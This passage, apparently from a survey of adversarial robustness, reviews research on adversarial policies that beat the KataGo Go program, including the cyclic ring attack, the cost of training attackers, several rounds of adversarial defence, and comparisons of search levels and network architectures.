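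The ceiling near 90% on CIFAR-10 has no direct equivalent for a simulated robot either. It arises partly because an attack can change what a picture shows while the benchmark keeps the old label. In a simulator, false observations leave the robot's true state and its reward unchanged, so the score never relies on an outdated label. A controller may have a ceiling for other reasons, such as the lack of memory that hurt the agent in the grid world.

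The strongest text attack also has to restart its search for every example, whereas an attacker against a controller can train once and reuse what it has learned in every later episode. A controller's small errors also accumulate over an episode. If it chooses the right action in 99% of attacked states, it would still make about ten wrong choices in a thousand steps, so the robot may fall in most episodes.

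## Go programs against attackers that keep learning

Go programs provide the fullest record of how learned policies fare against attackers newly trained to beat them. Longer adversarial training made these programs hard to beat with the attacks they had trained on, but new attackers still beat them, usually with a small fraction of the compute used to train the programs. Nobody appears to have attacked the largest Go networks yet, so it is unclear how much a larger network would help.

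### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19 points, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Neighboring stones of the same color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills all of a group's liberties, the whole group comes off the board.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position, gives a probability for every possible move, and estimates the chance of winning. It is trained by self-play, on games the program plays against itself, and learns to predict the moves that the search selects and the winner of each game. According to the project's page, the current public training run had produced about 95 million games by July 2026.

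Before each move, the search repeatedly follows a promising line of play to a new position, runs the network on that position, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Each repetition is called a visit, so the number of visits measures how much compute the program uses per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, estimate that a KataGo network from December 2023 needs only 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

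The researchers chose Go because robustness should be easier to achieve there than in most settings. The attacker can make only legal moves, and skill and robustness don't conflict in principle, because perfect play would be both the strongest and the hardest to exploit.

### The cyclic attack

The simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked were not especially skilled, so they may have failed for lack of ability. To test a superhuman policy, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Like KataGo, the adversary searches before each move, but it predicts KataGo's replies by running KataGo's own network, without access to the network's weights or gradients.

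The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass its turn too early. A hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the patched program, and the new adversary found a weakness they could not patch by hand.

This second method is the cyclic attack. The adversary places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, as a human amateur would almost always do. But it rates the ring as safe until it is too late, and then loses the whole ring at once.

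The adversary, using 600 visits per move, won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move and 72% at 10 million. The adversary's network has about 1 million parameters, compared with 47 million for KataGo's, and the adversary loses to human amateurs at ordinary Go. The attack also works against several other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, offers an explanation in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*. He suspects that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information between neighboring points, which gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases. In a ring, the information could travel all the way around and spoil the count. Such rings are so rare in normal play that training does little to push the network toward a more complicated method. Wu is more than 70% confident that the main cause is the combination of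 convolutional networks and scarce data on rings.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

Tseng and colleagues measure how hard a policy is to beat by its training-compute robustness, the least compute that trains an opponent able to beat it at a stated rate. For a victim $\pi$ and a win rate $w$, this is

$$R_w(\pi) = \min_{T}\big\{\,C(T) \;:\; \Pr[\pi_T \text{ beats } \pi] \ge w\,\big\},$$

where $T$ is a way of training an opponent, $C(T)$ is the compute it takes and $\pi_T$ is the resulting opponent. The opponent may not use more compute per move than the victim. Dividing $R_w$ by the compute that trained the victim gives the relative robustness, which makes it easier to compare victims that cost different amounts to train.

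Training the original victim took 21,681 V100 GPU-days, and training the adversary took 2,223. The relative robustness at a 97% win rate is therefore at most 10%. It could be lower, because another training method might reach the same win rate with less compute. At a 50% win rate, relative robustness can't exceed 100%, since an attacker could repeat the victim's training to get an equal opponent. An attacker who can copy the victim's weights can reach 50% without any training.

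### Three networks from KataGo's own training

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo playing without search won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

New attackers did much better. Wang and colleagues trained the first one in the table, and Tseng and colleagues trained the other two. Each started from an earlier attacker, so the table gives both its total training and the part directed at the new victim. The victims used 4,096 visits per move.

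| Victim | Network | Victim's GPU-days | Attacker's GPU-days, total | Attacker's GPU-days, new | Attacker's total as share of victim's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 60 blocks, 320 channels | 25,888 | 3,378 | 1,155 | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 18 blocks, 384 channels | 33,482 | 4,476 | 1,098 | 13% | 65% |
| May 2024 | 18 blocks, 384 channels | 41,511 | 3,671 | 293 | 9% | 75% |

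KataGo's network also changed between versions, so attackers' higher win rates against the longer-trained versions may not be due to the extra training. By a rough count from layer sizes, the 60-block network has about 110 million parameters, while the 18-block network, which uses a newer design, has 26 million. The largest victim lost least often, but that isn't good evidence that size helps, because each victim faced a different attacker.

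The attackers also had different training schedules and settings. The attacker trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the attacker trained against the December network itself won only 27%. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attacker had settled by chance on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. Part of the apparent decline in robustness therefore comes from better attackers.

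The defence also used very little compute. KataGo had used 23,099 GPU-days when adversarial training began, and 41,511 by May 2024. If 0.3% of the games in between started from adversarial positions and used as much compute as other games, the defence took only about 55 GPU-days. This is less than a fifth of the 293 GPU-days that Tseng and colleagues used to adapt their attacker to the May 2024 network. The results of these seventeen months therefore provide little evidence about what much more adversarial training would do.

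KataGo could learn to resist particular attacks quickly. Tseng and colleagues had found another weakness in the December 2023 network, the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives the adversary two stones. A rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from recapturing, and an adversary group that seemed dead survives. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits with 6% of the victim's compute. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both the gift attacker and the December cyclic attacker to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. However, the new cyclic attacker still won 75% of its games.

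### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues then tried to exhaust the possible attacks by alternating between attack and defence. They started with the June 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. Each round had two stages:

1. The victim trained on a mixture of games, 82% against itself and 18% against a frozen copy of the latest attacker. This stage ended when its win rate stopped improving.
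2. The attacker trained against a frozen copy of the new victim. The victim had few visits at first, and usually got twice as many each time the attacker won often enough.

The self-play games were meant to preserve the victim's general skill. The last column of the table gives the largest amount of search that each attacker faced in training.

| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most victim visits in attack training |
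|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days in total, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days that training defences took. Every victim quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The final victim also beat all the earlier attackers. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's own summary, explains that this protection did not carry over to attackers the victim had not trained against. The ninth attacker, which was not used in the victim's training, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

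Training that attacker, including every earlier round, took 26% as much compute as training the final victim. The victim's total also includes the compute used to train the original adversary and the eight attackers that followed it, because its defence depended on them. Someone who already had the eighth attacker would need only the last 1,005 GPU-days of training, or 3.6% of the victim's total.

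A fairer test uses an attacker that never trained against the intermediate victims. Tseng and colleagues trained one from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It still learned to capture a ring of the final victim's stones, by leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture and then threatening to cut the ring at a weak link. The victim repaired the link instead of capturing any of those stones, and lost the whole ring on the next move. After 1,401 GPU-days of training, 5% of the victim's compute, this attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

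Another new attacker started from the finished cyclic adversary and needed only 211 more GPU-days of training. It passed for the first few moves and then built a ring. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096.

The defence seems to have increased the compute needed for strong attacks. The attacker that beat the original KataGo network at 4,096 visits trained for 2,223 GPU-days. The only known attacker that beats the final victim at that level of search trained for 7,337, about 3.3 times as many. Both figures are upper limits, so the real increase could be larger or smaller. The two new attackers had stopped improving when their training ended, but they might still have succeeded at high search with more training, because the original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked there.

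The final victim was also slightly weaker in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it lost 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits, and the original KataGo network won 66% of games against it when both used the same amount of search.

These nine rounds are weak evidence that longer adversarial training can't work. From the fifth round to the eighth, progress was so slow that the attackers never trained against a victim with more than 64 visits. The last four defences therefore trained against attackers that were weak against victims using more search, and Tseng and colleagues doubt how much the victim could learn from them. The amount of adversarial play was also small, at about 50 GPU-days (18% of the 282), which is close to the estimate for KataGo's own defence.

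### What extra search buys

A Go program can also search more during play. Unlike a larger network or longer training, extra search leaves the weights unchanged, so an operator can add it to a finished policy. However, it requires additional compute on every move.

Converting win rates into Elo differences shows how much each doubling of search helps a victim. In ordinary play, doubling KataGo's speed, which allows twice as many visits in the same time, is worth roughly 150 to 250 Elo points, according to the project's page. The final column of the table is the victim's total Elo gain divided by the number of doublings between the two levels of search.

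| Victim | Attacker | Attacker's win rate with less search | With more search | Elo gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | 40 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 40 |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
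| Final victim of the nine rounds | New, from the early version | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 270 |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | New, passes first | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 300 |

Extra search helps at least as much against the last two attackers as it would in an ordinary game, but far less against the first four. Diminishing returns could explain part of this gap, because the first four rows cover much higher levels of search. But Tseng and colleagues made a direct comparison and also found that a victim needs more extra search to overcome the strongest attackers than to beat a copy of itself.

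This probably happens because the search relies on the same network that misjudges the ring. If the network rates a ring as safe, the search rarely examines the moves that capture it. More visits help once the search looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* similarly suggests that the attacks delay the collapse by enough moves for the network to miss it.

The attackers could win even when they searched less than their victims. With the victim at 512 visits, the gift attacker and the two new attackers against the final victim won 13% to 29% of games without search and 55% to 91% with 64 visits. About half of an attacker's visits run its own small network, which takes much less compute than the victim's.

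An attacker's success at high search is also hard to predict from its training. The attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained against KataGo and the final victim all faced at most 1,024 visits in the last stage of training. Three still worked at 65,536 visits, but the others failed at much lower levels. Starting from an attacker that already worked at high search may have helped, but the attacker that began by passing also started this way and failed. A safety test that uses one attacker trained at low search could therefore easily miss a serious weakness.

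### Changing the architecture

Wu attributes the vulnerability partly to convolutional networks, because each layer combines information only from neighboring points. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The final network has 16 layers and 29 million parameters. It reached an estimated superhuman level with 65,536 visits, and the program won two of three games against professionals.

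Tseng and colleagues then trained the original cyclic adversary against the transformer for another 409 GPU-days, after which it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Without this extra training, the adversary won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, although it had trained only against a convolutional network. Convolutions therefore can't be the whole cause, but the explanation that rings are rare in the training data is still consistent with these results.

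The transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, while its attacker used 2,632 in total, or 467% as much. The transformer appears extremely robust by this relative measure, partly because its own training was so short and partly because most of the attacker's compute went into the original adversary, before the transformer existed.

This experiment also provides some evidence about size and training length. The transformer began with 4 layers and 8 million parameters, then grew to 8 layers and finally to 16. Each larger network started from random weights and learned from games that the smaller networks had played. Vulnerability to the cyclic attack appeared early in training and dropped briefly after each change of network, but showed no sign of declining with more self-play.

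A small convolutional network with 3 million parameters, which Tseng and colleagues trained for comparison, also became more vulnerable as it became stronger at Go. It developed the weakness at a lower playing strength than the transformer, which suggests at most a slight advantage for transformers. Additional ordinary training did not protect either network. The effect of size is less clear, because the larger transformers may have learned the weakness from the smaller ones' games.

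Tseng and colleagues found that the transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13 × 13 board, and they built a ring on an 11 × 11 board that it misjudged with 512 visits. A deeper transformer might conceivably cope better with large rings, but they point out that a lack of depth should matter less on a small board.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a mixture of the two designs, called ResTNet. It places transformer blocks between convolutional ones, so the network can recognize local patterns before it relates distant parts of the board. Their experiments on a 9 × 9 board separate architecture from size fairly well:

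| Order of the six blocks | Parameters | Time per evaluation | Win rate against KataGo networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All convolutional | 7.1 million | 3.1 ms | 54.6% |
| Transformers third and last | 6.0 million | 4.6 ms | 60.8% |
| Transformers first and last | 6.0 million | 4.6 ms | 43.9% |

The best mixture won more games with fewer parameters, though each evaluation took about 50% longer. The two mixed networks contain the same blocks in different orders and differ by 17 points. These figures come from ordinary play with equal thinking time, so they measure only nominal performance.

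For the full 19 × 19 board, Ju and colleagues trained two 10-block networks, one convolutional and one mixed, on a million games between strong human players. They tested the cyclic attack on both, using 24 games from Wang and colleagues. The attack's chance of success was 70.4% against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. Since the number of blocks and the training data were the same, architecture is a much more likely cause of the difference than size.

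However, this test used only the original adversary. KataGo's May 2023 network also resisted that adversary, but a newly trained adversary then won 47% of games against it. Without a new attacker trained against ResTNet, the result doesn't show how hard the network is to beat.

### More attacks or a larger network

Tseng and colleagues conclude that victims need to train against many more attacks. Defending against any one attack takes little compute, so a victim that trained against a large enough collection might have no weaknesses left to exploit. Finding those attacks takes much more compute, and they suggest developing faster methods that produce a wider variety. They also suggest training against a population of strategies, like the adversaries of Vinitsky and colleagues, and continuing to update the victim while an attacker is learning.

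Their results partly support this view. Victims reliably learned to resist the attacks they trained against, and the successful new attacks were mostly variations on the same ring. But a human who understands one version can defend against all of them. The final victim had trained against nine attackers, including the original adversary, and at 4,096 visits it still lost most games against the next attacker. It had learned the particular shapes but not the general rule. More examples might have taught it that rule, or its network may have been too small to learn it.

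KataGo's networks are small by current standards. The universal law of robustness gives only limited support to the idea that they are too small to be robust, because it applies to networks that memorize noise, and a network with 47 million parameters trained on 2.9 billion positions can hardly do that. Text classifiers are a closer comparison, since larger ones kept more of their robustness when the attack changed slightly.

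Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate 16-layer transformer on games from KataGo's stronger networks, and it became about 277 Elo points stronger than the transformer they attacked. This suggests that the original network could have represented much better play than it learned, although it doesn't prove that the network could have represented a reliable defence against rings.

KataGo's networks have since grown. The first with 28 blocks and 512 channels appeared in May 2024, and one with 40 blocks and 768 channels began generating self-play games in April 2026. If the parameter count is proportional to the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, these have about 73 million and 235 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the 18-block network. Tseng and colleagues left out the 28-block network because their attack software didn't support it. *Transformers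 are here*, a note from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo also released transformer networks in the summer of 2026, and that they give stronger analysis at nearly the same speed. It does not discuss adversarial attacks. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained new attackers against any of these networks.

The newest network differs from the earlier victims in both size and training, so attacking it alone could not separate the effects of the two. Experimenters would have to train several sizes of one architecture against the same collection of attacks, then repeat this with a smaller collection. If the larger networks resisted new attackers better after the same training, that would show that capacity matters. If robustness depended mainly on the number of attacks in the collection, that would support the view of Tseng and colleagues. With five sizes,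 two collections and three new attackers for each victim, at 1,400 GPU-days per attacker, the attacks alone would take 42,000 GPU-days, about as much as KataGo's entire training had used by May 2024.

The experimenters would also need to compare the victims at equal compute per move, because a larger network uses more compute on each visit. An attacker also has to run the victim's network throughout training, so doubling the compute needed to run the victim can nearly double the compute needed for the attack, even if the victim is no harder to beat. The relative measure largely corrects for this, since the compute needed for the victim's own self-play grows at about the same rate.
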